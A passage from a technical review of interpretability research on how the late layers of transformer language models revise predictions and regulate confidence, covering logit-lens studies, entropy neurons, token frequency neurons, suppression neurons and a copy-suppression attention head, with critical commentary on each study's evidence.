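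(The paper describes the accuracy after the jump in one place as the figure for that layer and in another as an average over that layer and the later ones.)

In Qwen, the answer is almost fixed at layer 25. It is less settled in the other models. In Llama, the average rank of 1.52 and its standard deviation of 0.81 imply that a different option still ranked first at layer 18 for about a third of the questions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set, the share was roughly half.

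Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that Llama could keep competitive accuracy without any of the layers after the jump, about 44% of the network. They didn't test this separately, but the shortened model's output would be exactly the lens reading at layer 18. On three of the four datasets, accuracy after the jump is 14 to 17 percentage points below the final accuracy, so the loss of accuracy would be substantial.

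The jump came at the same layer on all four datasets for Qwen and Mistral, and on three of four for Llama and Granite. It stayed in place when the number of options changed and, in all but one case, after fine-tuning. The researchers see this as a natural property of the architecture. A change of encoding would produce the same pattern, since it would also happen at a fixed layer whatever the question. It could also explain why accuracy before the jump is mostly near the 25% expected by chance.

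The late layers improved Qwen's accuracy more on QASC, a set of science questions, when the researchers relabelled the answer options with Roman numerals. On the same questions, accuracy rose 20 points with Roman numerals, from 57% after the jump to a final 77%, but only 2 points with letters, from 70% to 72%. Some of what the late layers do may therefore be writing out the label of an answer the model has already found. Copying activations between runs could test this, but the study used only the lens.

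### Wrong answers that turn right

*On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* counts how many answers a layer corrects and, separately, how many it makes wrong. Net accuracy doesn't show these two numbers.

 

That 2026 paper studies masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens in any order instead of writing from left to right. It counts how many wrong predictions become right, and how many right ones become wrong, from one layer to the next. Both happen in the later layers, but corrections increase more. The counts don't show whether the earlier prediction for a corrected token was wrong or was right but couldn't yet be read out.

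Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, tried to settle that question for ordinary language models. The main test set has 278 pairs of contexts that differ only in a word or phrase such as a negation, so that the right answer changes from one to the other. For each context, Deng takes the logit-lens margin $m(\ell)$ between the same two candidate answers at layer $\ell$, then subtracts one context's margin from the other's:

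$$D(\ell) = m_a(\ell) - m_b(\ell)$$

The subtraction removes any bias toward one answer that both contexts share. If $D$ at some layer has the opposite sign from its final value, the lens favours the wrong answers at that layer. Deng calls the largest such reversal between 25% and 90% of the network's depth the wrong-dip. It appears in models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, although at least 97% of their final answers are right. Since the measure uses the worst of many layers, random fluctuation around zero would also produce a dip.

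As a causal test, Deng copied the vector from a middle layer into a neutral prompt and ran the model's remaining layers on it. The copied vectors pushed the model toward the wrong token, which is much better evidence than the lens reading that the middle layers favor that token. The test also showed a large error in the lens. For Llama-3-8B, the average dip was 0.72 with the lens and 0.023 with the copying test. If the two numbers are on the same scale, nearly all of Llama's apparent preference for the wrong token came from the lens.

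The effect is larger on questions about who did what to whom, where the copying test gave 0.47 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.29 for Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.16 and 0.05 on the negation pairs. The instruction-tuned version had a clearly larger dip than the base model in Qwen2.5 models with at least 3 billion parameters, but a slightly smaller one in Llama-3-8B.

It is less clear that the very last layers make the correction. When Deng removed what the last 15% of layers added, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the negation pairs fell only from 98% to 95%, so most answers were already correct and readable by 85% of the depth.

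The answers that did flip when Deng weakened those layers were mostly ones with large dips. On the who-did-what questions, 29.3% of answers in the third with the largest dips flipped, compared with 3.4% in the third with the smallest. Deng treats this as causal confirmation, but the association is partly automatic when the layers are removed completely. Removing them gives the lens reading at 85% depth, which lies inside the range used to measure the dip, so an item with a wrong reading there has a dip and flips by definition.

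Compression gives a more independent test, because the late layers still run. Deng compressed the late MLPs of the base Qwen2.5-0.5B by approximating their weight matrices with simpler ones, and items with large dips were 3 to 3.7 times as likely to flip. When Deng compressed the middle MLPs or rounded all the weights to 8 bits, the flips had no clear relation to the dip. These results support late correction. However, in the two larger models Deng tested, deleting half the neurons in middle-layer MLPs also affected large-dip items most, so a large dip may partly mark items that are fragile under several kinds of damage.

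### Right answers that turn wrong

Late layers can also make answers worse. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models classification prompts with up to 40 worked examples. In some prompts every label was wrong, with each class consistently given another class's label. Up to a certain layer, the logit-lens readings were about equally accurate whether the labels were correct or incorrect. After that layer, accuracy rose with correct labels and fell with incorrect ones. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets.

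The researchers used the plain logit lens, which can have a constant bias toward one label. To keep this bias from producing the result in tasks with two classes, they compared the correct label's probability with its own median over the dataset. They also removed parts of the late layers from three models. The table shows average accuracy over 14 datasets after wrong examples, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

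| Model | Whole model | Without late layers | Without late attention heads | Without late MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 38.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 44.8% |

Removing whole late layers only repeats the logit-lens reading. Removing just the attention heads tests something different, because the late MLPs still run and can translate the prediction. In GPT-J, the heads account for the entire drop in performance. With correct examples, removing the heads lowered GPT-J's score by only about one point. The evidence is weaker for GPT-2 XL, and the differences for GPT-NeoX are within the margin of error.

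Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to attention heads that attend to the labels of similar earlier examples and copy them. Removing five such heads, about 1% of the total, closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between right and wrong examples on average, and accuracy with right examples barely changed. Together with the tuned-lens readings of Belrose and colleagues, this makes the late loss of accuracy one of the better-supported changes of prediction. Whether it is a mistake depends on whether the goal is correct labels or next-token prediction. If 40 items in a text have been mislabelled in the same way, the next one probably will be too, so copying the pattern may be good next-token prediction.

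Later, similar reports have weaker support. In Phi-4-Reasoning, Curth and colleagues found up to 50% accuracy on chains of ten relations at intermediate layers but 10% at the output, where the top token was often a blank to fill in ("___"). They attribute this partly to the prompt, which lacked the chat format used in the model's training. A blank counts as a wrong answer, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the last layers changed the prediction to a different relation. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal recorded a smaller loss for Llama on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, from 41% after the jump to 32% at the end. They used only 100 questions, so chance could explain much of that loss, and after fine-tuning, accuracy rose over the same layers.

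When an image and text conflict, models that process both often form the correct answer from the image in their intermediate layers, then switch to the answer the text suggests, according to *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026). Changing the decoding procedure, without retraining, recovers some of the correct answers, so these must still be available inside the model. However, recovering them doesn't identify which late components shifted the prediction towards the text's answer.

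## How do the last layers adjust confidence across the whole vocabulary?

Logit-lens readings of many models become less confident in the final layers, but the studies that found this did not identify the components responsible. Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons in the last layer's MLP that regulate confidence and described two kinds. Entropy neurons make the final normalisation shrink or enlarge all the logits together. Token frequency neurons shift the logits of common tokens up or down relative to those of rare ones.

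### Large neurons that barely reach the logits

Each neuron adds its activation times a fixed output vector $w$ to the residual stream, so $Ww$ gives its direct effect on the logits per unit of activation. Katz and Belinkov noticed in 2023 that some GPT-2 neurons have a long output vector but almost no direct effect on the logits, and speculated that these neurons add a constant bias to the stream. Gurnee and colleagues rediscovered these neurons in 2024 and named them entropy neurons after finding that raising their activations changed the output's entropy more than raising other neurons' activations did.

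To find such neurons in GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues compared each last-layer neuron's output vector with every token's row $W_v$ of the unembedding, and took the variance of the cosine similarities over the vocabulary:

$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w) = \mathrm{Var}_v\left(\frac{W_v \cdot w}{\lVert W_v\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}\right)$$

A low value means that the neuron either changes all tokens' logits by about the same amount, which has almost no effect on the softmax output, or hardly changes them at all. A few neurons have a very low value but a long output vector. Weight decay penalises long vectors, so it should have shrunk these unless they lowered the loss in some other way. Stolfo and colleagues studied six of them more closely.

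### Directions that the unembedding almost ignores

A vector can only be long and have little effect on the logits if the unembedding nearly ignores its direction. Singular value decomposition finds such directions. It writes the matrix as $W = U\Sigma V^\top$, where the columns $v_i$ of $V$ are perpendicular directions in the residual stream and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the factor by which $W$ stretches a vector along $v_i$. For any addition $c$ to the stream,

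$$\lVert Wc\rVert^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\,(v_i\cdot c)^2$$

GPT-2 Small has 768 such directions. Their singular values, sorted from largest to smallest, drop sharply to almost zero around index 755, so the model can write along about a dozen directions with hardly any direct effect on its logits. This is surprising because a map from 768 numbers to 50,257 could easily keep every direction distinct.

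Stolfo and colleagues call these directions an effective null space because their singular values are small but not zero. They define $\rho$ as the length of the part of a neuron's output vector that lies in this space, divided by the vector's full length. In GPT-2 Small they use the last 12 directions, for which a random vector would have a $\rho$ of about 0.125. The six entropy neurons write almost entirely within this space.

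The size of the near-null space depends on the chosen cutoff. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) counted 40 near-null directions in the same model.

Dropout during training may help create the space. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether they were trained with dropout on the residual stream. The version with dropout had lower singular values, especially the ten or so smallest. This comparison covers only one pair of small models and doesn't show that entropy neurons need dropout. The space may also have other uses, since earlier work by Cancedda linked the same directions to attention sinks, the tendency of many attention heads to attend mostly to the first token.

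### How a longer vector lowers confidence

As in the three-token example, an addition with no direct effect can still lengthen the residual vector, so the final normalisation shrinks every logit. If an entropy neuron adds $c$ at right angles to the existing vector $x$, every logit is multiplied by about

$$\frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert x\rVert^2 + \lVert c\rVert^2}}$$

With LayerNorm, both lengths are measured after subtracting the mean of the entries. If $x$ has length 100 and $c$ has length 50, the factor is 0.89, which has the same effect as raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 1.12. This change falls almost entirely in the rescaling part of the final-layer correction.

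The same mechanism can raise confidence. If $x$ already points partly opposite to $c$, the addition can shorten the vector, and the logits then grow. The entropy neurons of GPT-2 Small share only about a dozen directions, so the effect of one neuron can depend on what the others have written to those directions.

### Freezing the normalisation scale

Stolfo and colleagues tested this account by comparing a neuron's total effect with its direct effect. Let $x$ be the last residual vector and $x'$ the same vector after replacing the neuron's activation $n$ with its average $\bar n$, so that $x' = x + (\bar n - n)\,w$. The total effect lets the normalisation scale $s$ respond to the change, while the direct effect keeps the old scale:

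$$\mathrm{TE} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\mathcal L(s(x)Wx) - \mathcal L(s(x')Wx')\bigr|$$

$$\mathrm{DE} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\mathcal L(s(x)Wx) - \mathcal L(s(x)Wx')\bigr|$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the loss on the actual next token. The quantity $1 - \mathrm{DE}/\mathrm{TE}$ estimates the share of the neuron's effect that passes through the normalisation. The estimate is rough because both terms average absolute changes and the direct effect can partly oppose the effect of rescaling.

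On 25,600 tokens of web text, the direct effect of GPT-2 Small's six entropy neurons was much smaller than their total effect, and for some of them it was only a small fraction of the total. Randomly chosen neurons did not show such a large gap. About 80% of the effect of the model's entropy neurons passed through the normalisation.

The results were similar in LLaMA2 7B, which uses RMSNorm. A distinct group of its last-layer neurons writes mostly into the near-null space, and again about 80% of their effect came through the normalisation. Across 4,000 tokens, replacing their activations with averages changed the output's entropy but rarely the top token. The share was also about 80% in Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B. Most of the effect of the supposed entropy neurons in those models is direct, so rescaling explains their effect less well.

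Baroni and colleagues tested the mechanism differently, using the GPT-2 models in which they had replaced every LayerNorm with a fixed linear map. In GPT-2 Medium, they found the same three leading entropy neurons before and after the replacement. In the original model, setting these three neurons to their average activations lowered the entropy by over 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. The same intervention had no measurable effect on either in the model without LayerNorm.

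This agrees well with the frozen-scale test, since the neurons kept their large output vectors and lost only the step that turned length into smaller logits. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because fine-tuning alone weakened the neurons' effect, but did not remove it, in a control model that kept its LayerNorms.

GPT-2 Medium also became more confident without LayerNorm. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53 nats, and its calibration error rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Losing the entropy neurons doesn't explain all the effects of removing LayerNorm. In the control version of GPT-2 Small, disabling the three leading entropy neurons lowered the entropy to that of the version without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06. In GPT-2 XL, removing LayerNorm barely changed the entropy (2.40 to 2.38 nats). Baroni and colleagues also report that disabling entropy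 neurons had a different effect in GPT-2 XL, but their description of the difference conflicts with their results for GPT-2 Medium, so its direction is unclear.

### A fixed bonus for common words

A model with no information about the next token minimizes its expected loss by predicting the unigram distribution. GPT-2 can encode part of that distribution in the learned bias of its final LayerNorm, which adds a fixed, token-specific amount to each logit.

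Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) found in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* that these bonuses have a rank correlation of 0.78 with word frequency in GPT-2 Small. They then averaged each model's predictions over 5,000 texts, with and without the bias, and measured the KL divergence between each average and the unigram distribution.

| Model | Divergence with the bias | Divergence without it | Perplexity with the bias | Perplexity without it |
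|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.14 | 0.83 | 19.4 | 65.9 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.14 | 0.34 | 14.6 | 21.3 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.14 | 0.17 | 12.7 | 13.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.14 | 0.17 | 11.4 | 12.1 |

Without the bias, GPT-2 Small gives far too much probability to rare words. The two largest models hardly need the bias, so they must encode most information about word frequency elsewhere. Models with RMSNorm have no such bias.

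When Kobayashi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on abstracts of machine-learning papers, the rank correlation between the bonuses and the word frequencies in those abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62. Fine-tuning therefore adapts the bias to new text, but because each bonus is fixed, it cancels out of any final-layer correction.

### Token frequency neurons

Neurons can adjust for token frequency differently at each position. Stolfo and colleagues studied this in Pythia 410M because its training text, the Pile, was public, so they could count how often each token occurred. Over 10,000 tokens, the model's less confident predictions tended to be closer to the unigram distribution.

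They define a frequency direction with one entry for each token $i$ in the vocabulary:

$$v_i = \log p^{\text{freq}}_i - \text{mean}(\log p^{\text{freq}})$$

Adding a positive multiple of $v$ to the logits favours common tokens, and subtracting one favours rare tokens. To test whether a neuron works through this direction, Stolfo and colleagues set its activation to the average, which changes the logits from $z$ to $z'$. They then restore the original component along $v$:

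$$\tilde z' = z' + \frac{z\cdot v - z'\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$$

If the neuron matters mainly because it shifts common tokens against rare ones, restoring this component should undo most of the change in loss. It did so to a substantial degree for five last-layer neurons of Pythia 410M. In GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, the strongest examples owed about 60% of their effect to the frequency direction. (For GPT-2 the researchers estimated frequencies from a public imitation of its training data.)

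For some other neurons, restoring the component increased the effect on the loss. Their shift along the frequency direction normally offsets something else they do.

The test doesn't fully separate token frequency neurons from entropy neurons. Shrinking every logit also shrinks the component along $v$, so restoring that component also undoes part of the rescaling.

### How suppressing common tokens can bring a prediction closer to their frequencies

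Neuron 23.417 of Pythia 410M (number 417 in layer 23, the last layer) is a token frequency neuron. When its activation rises, the output moves towards the unigram distribution and becomes less confident. The neuron suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, which is the opposite of what one would expect given that effect.

This is possible if the prediction already favours common tokens more than the unigram distribution does. Suppose three tokens make up 60%, 30% and 10% of a corpus, and the model predicts them with probabilities of 78%, 20% and 2%. Subtracting half of $v$ from the logits changes these probabilities to 70%, 25% and 5%. The most common token loses probability, but the KL divergence of the prediction from the unigram distribution falls from 0.12 to 0.03 nats, and the entropy rises from 0.59 to 0.74 nats.

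More generally, subtracting a small multiple of $v$ changes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^{\text{freq}}\,\|\,p)$ at the rate

$$\sum_i p^{\text{freq}}_i v_i \;-\; \sum_i p_i v_i$$

The left-hand sum is the average log-frequency of a token drawn from the corpus, and the right-hand sum is the same average for a token drawn from the model's prediction. Suppressing common tokens brings the prediction closer to the unigram distribution whenever the right-hand sum is larger.

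Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model is on average biased towards common tokens, beyond what their frequency would justify. The neuron's sign is weaker evidence for this than it looks. If the model's predictions averaged over a whole corpus matched the unigram distribution exactly, the two sums would also be equal on average, though the model could still favour common tokens too much at some positions and too little at others. Kobayashi and colleagues measured GPT-2's average predictions and found them fairly close to the unigram distribution.

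The plot for neuron 23.417 also covers only positions where the model's top token was right. Common tokens are probably overrepresented there because they are easier to predict. The neuron may therefore correct an excess at those positions even if the model doesn't have the same bias in general.

### Repeated text

Repeated text is a natural place to study confidence regulation, because a model can often predict the next token of a repeated passage almost with certainty. Much of this ability comes from attention heads called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it.

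Stolfo and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on 100-token passages, each repeated once. In the second copy, the loss and the entropy fell sharply, and the activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. The researchers then clipped each neuron's activation during the second copy to its average from the first.

Clipping neuron 11.2378 reduced the entropy by up to 70%, so this neuron normally keeps the model from becoming even more certain. But the entropy in the second copy is already low, so a large percentage reduction can be a modest number of nats. Clipping neurons 11.584 and 11.2123 raised the entropy slightly, which means their response to repetition had made the model a little more confident.

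The effect was smaller in ordinary text. In 1,000 sequences from the web that repeat a run of six tokens, clipping neuron 11.2378 reduced the entropy by up to 20%. Another entropy neuron, 11.2870, is active mainly at the beginning of a repetition. That timing would suit a text in which "Mr." comes up again after "Mr. Smith", since a different name may follow.

To check that induction heads cause the neuron's response, Stolfo and colleagues forced selected heads to attend only to the first token, where heads often attend when they are inactive. Forcing one induction head in layer 5 to do this lowered the average activation of neuron 11.2378 from about 9 to 4. Forcing either of two other induction heads alone made little difference, but forcing all three together brought the activation close to its level in the first copy. Forcing heads in the same layers that don't perform induction had little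 effect.

The neuron seems to respond mostly to repetition, and less to which token comes next. When the researchers replaced the layer 5 head's output with its average over the second copies, which removes information about the particular token, the activation fell only from about 9 to 8. But adding the same average during the first copy barely raised the activation, so other components must also contribute. The MLPs in layers 8 to 10 and one attention head in the last layer have a strong direct effect on the neuron, and they may pass on the signal from the induction heads.

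### Hedging against confident mistakes

Lowering a model's confidence raises the loss slightly when its top token is right and reduces the loss much more when that token is wrong. Suppose a model assigns 99% probability to one token and 1% to another, and an entropy neuron reduces the logits by a fifth. The probabilities become 97.5% and 2.5%. The loss rises by 0.015 nats if the first token is right and falls by 0.90 nats, about sixty times as much, if the second is right.

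In this example, hedging lowers the average loss only if the top token is wrong more than about 1.6% of the time, while the model estimated 1%. An entropy neuron that lowers confidence helps where the rest of the model is overconfident but does harm where it is well calibrated.

Neuron 11.2378 fits this account on ordinary text. When Stolfo and colleagues clipped it to its average activation, the loss fell slightly on tokens that the model predicted correctly and rose sharply on some that it confidently got wrong. In one text, the model wrongly predicts "otherapy" after "Mes" with high confidence, and the neuron's activity limits the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B also raised the loss slightly on correct predictions and reduced it sharply on some confident errors.

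Token frequency neurons can make the model more confident on repeated text. In Pythia 410M, neuron 23.417 and several others became more active in the second copy, and clipping 23.417 or either of two others raised the entropy. In the earlier test, neuron 23.417 had lowered the model's confidence.

A possible explanation is that suppressing common tokens flattens a prediction only when the likely tokens are common. If the next word of a repeated passage is a rare name, its main competitors may be common words, and suppressing them sharpens the prediction. The same neuron could then lower confidence in "the" and raise it in a name while writing in the same direction.

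### Does hedging restrain copying?

If entropy neurons make a model less certain of repeated text, they might also stop it from copying false statements. Tighidet and colleagues tested this with prompts that contradict what a model has learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They classified each answer as copied ("Italy"), remembered ("France") or neither. They then fixed each entropy neuron's activation at its average and compared how the answers changed with the changes from doing the same to 100 random sets of neurons of the same size.

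The table gives the percentage of answers that changed to copying, with the average for the random sets in brackets.

| Model | Neither, changed to copied | Remembered, changed to copied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.3 (0.4) | 0.0 (1.2) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.0 (0.7) | 0.0 (0.3) |
| Phi-1.5 | 2.5 (0.3) | 0.4 (0.2) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0 (0.3) | 2.2 (0.6) |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.2 (0.2) | 0.5 (0.9) |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying. The results support this for some answers in every model, but give less support to the idea that the neurons favour remembered facts. In GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, disabling the entropy neurons turned fewer remembered answers into copied ones than disabling random neurons did. Overall, only 0.1 to 1% of all answers changed category.

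These changes are also hard to link to confidence. The models always output their top token, and shrinking all the logits by the same factor can't change which token that is. So any changed answer must come from what the entropy neurons write directly to the logits, which is supposed to be the minor part of their effect.

In some models, the results depended heavily on the replacement value. Setting the neurons to three standard deviations above their average changed 99.5% of Llama-3-8B's answers, while setting them to the average changed 0.5%. A near-null direction still has a small effect on the logits, and an extreme activation may make that effect large enough to reorder the tokens. The result at such a value is therefore weak evidence of what the neurons do at ordinary activations.

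The study also found that in Llama-3-8B, the neurons that write most into the near-null space have shorter output vectors than other neurons. A search restricted to long output vectors, one of the usual criteria for finding these neurons, would miss them.

### Entropy neurons after post-training

Training a base model to follow instructions often changes how confident it is. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether entropy neurons cause this change. In Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, they selected the ten neurons with the lowest LogitVar from the quarter of last-layer neurons with the longest output vectors. They then did the same in fine-tuned versions of these models.

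At least eight of the ten neurons were the same in each comparison. For the shared neurons, a ratio that combines the length of the output vector with LogitVar differed by at most about 2% of its typical value. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the differences in confidence.

That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, which concerns only the neurons' output weights. Neuron 11.2378 in GPT-2 Small also has fixed output weights, but its effect changes greatly when text repeats because earlier components drive its activation. Post-training could change confidence by making the same neurons more or less active. Measuring their activations or disabling them in both models would test this. The selection by length is also a concern for Llama-3.1-8B, given what Tighidet and colleagues found in the closely related Llama-3-8B.

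### What attribution and the lenses pick up

Direct logit attribution holds the normalisation scale fixed, so it misses almost all of neuron 11.2378's effect on repeated text. The total-effect test captures this effect because it recomputes the scale after changing the neuron.

Attribution does detect token frequency neurons, because they write directly to the logits. But each neuron's effect is spread over tens of thousands of tokens, and a list of the tokens it promotes most may look like a meaningless collection of rare fragments. Comparing the neuron's credits across the whole vocabulary with the tokens' log-frequencies is more informative.

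A logit-lens reading taken before the last layer lacks the additions of that layer's neurons, so both effects appear in the final-layer correction. Entropy neurons contribute mainly to the rescaling part. Any other addition that changes the vector's length also contributes to it, so a large rescaling part is not by itself evidence of entropy neurons. Token frequency neurons contribute to the written part, along with everything else the layer writes to the logits.

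A tuned lens can hide some of the entropy neurons' effect. Its constant includes each neuron's average addition, and its matrix can account for some of the variation if the earlier vector linearly encodes that text is repeating. The lens's reading would then be less confident before the entropy neurons have acted, so its remaining difference from the output would understate their effect.

The default Jacobian lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignores the last layer, so it misses any entropy neurons there.

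## How do the last layers raise or lower particular tokens?

Entropy neurons and token frequency neurons shift almost every logit. Other late components act on a few tokens, for instance by raising the logits of years or lowering the logit of a word that the text has just used. These changes come from what the final layers write to the residual stream, since rescaling can't change the ranking of tokens. The most detailed evidence comes from GPT-2, Pythia and a Chinchilla model from DeepMind.

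### Neurons that promote or suppress a set of tokens

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) used weights alone to identify neurons that raise or lower particular tokens. They studied five GPT-2 Medium models trained from different random starting weights. They compared each neuron's output vector with every token's row of the unembedding matrix to see how far the neuron, when active, raises or lowers each logit. A neuron that acts on a small set of tokens strongly affects their logits and barely affects the rest, so the distribution of its effects has a long tail on one side.

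Two statistics detect such a tail. If $x_v$ is the effect on token $v$, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the vocabulary, they are

$$\text{skew} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_v[(x_v-\mu)^3]}{\sigma^3}, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_v[(x_v-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}$$

Gurnee and colleagues found prediction neurons, which raise a small set of tokens, and suppression neurons, which lower one. One of their prediction neurons raises whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, and one of their suppression neurons lowers tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. Both kinds can be identified from the kurtosis and skew of a neuron's effects across the vocabulary, which would be 3 and 0 for a normal distribution. If a neuron raises 350 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens by the same amount and doesn't change the rest, the kurtosis is about 142 and the skew about +12. If it lowers those tokens instead,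 the kurtosis stays the same and the skew becomes about −12. They also found partition neurons, which raise one large part of the vocabulary and lower the other, such as tokens with and without a leading space.

Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the network onwards, but suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them at the very end. All five models show this pattern. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters gave largely the same result, which suggests that GPT-2's shared input and output matrix isn't the cause.

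Lad and colleagues repeated the count in 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families. The number of prediction neurons peaks at around 85% of the network's depth and then falls, while suppression neurons are densest in the final layers of every model. In the Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer are prediction neurons and 25% are suppression neurons, which is 5 to 8 times the density in GPT-2 and 3 to 7 times the density in Pythia.

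These neuron counts don't measure how much the neurons change the logits. A layer with more suppression neurons may still raise more logits than it lowers on a given input, because the effect also depends on the activations. The skew test also assumes that active neurons have positive activations. That is nearly true of GPT-2, whose activation function never goes below about −0.17. Many newer models use gated MLPs, where each activation is the product of two quantities and can be strongly negative, which reverses the neuron's effect. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) found that in gated models, nearly half the components carrying a prediction had negative activations. A count from the weights alone therefore can't show whether suppression also prevails in the last layers of a gated model such as Llama 3.2.

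### Why suppress a token that may be right?

The suppression neurons of Gurnee and colleagues activate far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the logits of year tokens tends to be active just before a year. The researchers suggest that such a neuron responds when a year is plausible but not certain. They also suggest that many prediction and suppression neurons each provide a noisy estimate of whether a year comes next, and that the sum of these estimates is better calibrated than any one of them. The researchers didn't test this explanation by disabling the neurons.

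A small experiment by Lad and colleagues gives the idea some support. They trained linear classifiers on the activations of 32 prediction and suppression neurons to tell whether the next token was "ing". The best single-neuron classifiers used suppression neurons. Classifiers that combined several prediction neurons did better still, and sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy. That last comparison favours the classifiers, which only had to separate two classes on a balanced dataset, while the model had to rank "ing" above the rest of its vocabulary. But the experiment confirms that suppression neurons carry information about whether the tokens they suppress will come next.

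A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), traced neurons that activate on the same inputs in separately trained models. In GPT-2 Medium, almost all of these shared neurons in the later layers are prediction, suppression or partition neurons. The paper found that shared neurons are most stable during training in layers 10 and 11, and that setting their outputs to zero changes the model's predictions. However, it describes shared neurons in the early layers as especially important, so the result provides little evidence about late suppression.

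### A head that suppresses copying

An attention head can lower different tokens depending on the text. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies L10H7, which is head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, the second-to-last layer (layers are numbered from 0 to 11). After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favour "love", because words that have appeared once often appear again. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which raises the probability of "war".

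To see how typical this is, the researchers replaced the head's output with its average and sampled from the 5% of completions whose loss changed most. These completions accounted for half of the head's overall benefit. In 80% of the sample, a token from the context was among the ten most likely predictions when the head ran, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens the head lowered most.

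The weights show how the head does this. One product of matrices gives the logits that the head adds when it attends to a given token:

$$W_U\,W_{OV}\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

$W_E$ contains the input vectors, and $\mathrm{MLP}_0$ is the first layer's MLP, which the researchers treat as part of the input lookup. $W_{OV}$ is the matrix that turns what the head attends to into the head's output. Each column shows how attending to one token changes the logits, and the diagonal entry is the effect on that token's own logit. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the diagonal entry is among the ten most negative in its column. So when the head attends to a token, it usually lowers that token's logit more than nearly all others.

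A second product describes where the head attends:

$$W_U\,W_{QK}\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

Each row simulates a position where the model is predicting one token, using a vector that points toward that token's unembedding vector. The row gives the attention score for every token that might have occurred earlier. In 95.7% of rows, the predicted token itself has the highest score. This match could be an accident of GPT-2 using the same matrix for input and output, but a comparison with input vectors on both sides suggested that the head responds to predictions and isn't just matching similar vectors.

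Both calculations use idealised inputs. To test the account on real text, McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept its output only from the 5% of context tokens that the logit lens ranked as most likely to come next. From each of these, they kept only the part that lowers the token's own logit. They then compared the KL divergence from the intact model with the divergence after replacing the head's direct contribution by its average:

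$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{\bar D_{\text{only copy suppression}}}{\bar D_{\text{average output}}}$$

The explained share was 76.9%. Restricting only which tokens the head could read from gave 95.2%, and restricting only what it could write gave 81.1%, so most of the unexplained part lies in what the head writes. In the 1% of cases where the head matters most, the explained share rose to 88.1%.

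This is unusually strong evidence about a single component because it covers ordinary web text rather than one narrow task. But the reduced head keeps its original attention weights, so the 76.9% measures how well copy suppression accounts for the head's output, given where and how strongly it attends. The researchers say they can't predict exactly when, or how much, the head will act.

The reason training produces such a head is also unclear. Unlike most other heads, L10H7 raises the output's entropy and reduces overconfidence, so it may exist to prevent confident mistakes. However, the paper also says that removing the head makes the model underconfident, which contradicts this. The head may instead exist to restrain copying by earlier heads, with better calibration as a side effect. GPT-2's shared matrix can't be the whole reason, because weaker copy suppression occurs in Pythia models,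 which have separate matrices. The same weight test also picked out two heads in GPT-2 Medium.

If the correction is measured from the vector just before the last layer, the lens reading already includes L10H7's effect. GPT-2 Small has a second such head, L11H10, in the last layer, and the two partly duplicate each other. If L10H7 has lowered the logit for "love", the word is no longer a strong prediction, so L11H10 tends to attend to it less. The size of the last layer's correction therefore depends on how much the previous layer has already suppressed.

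### Late MLPs that lower the leading token

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found a less selective kind of suppression in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct contribution to the centred logit of the token that the model finally ranked first. Late MLPs often lowered this logit, which means they worked against the model's own answer. Choosing the winning token after the fact is unlikely to explain this, because that choice favours tokens whose logits most layers raised.

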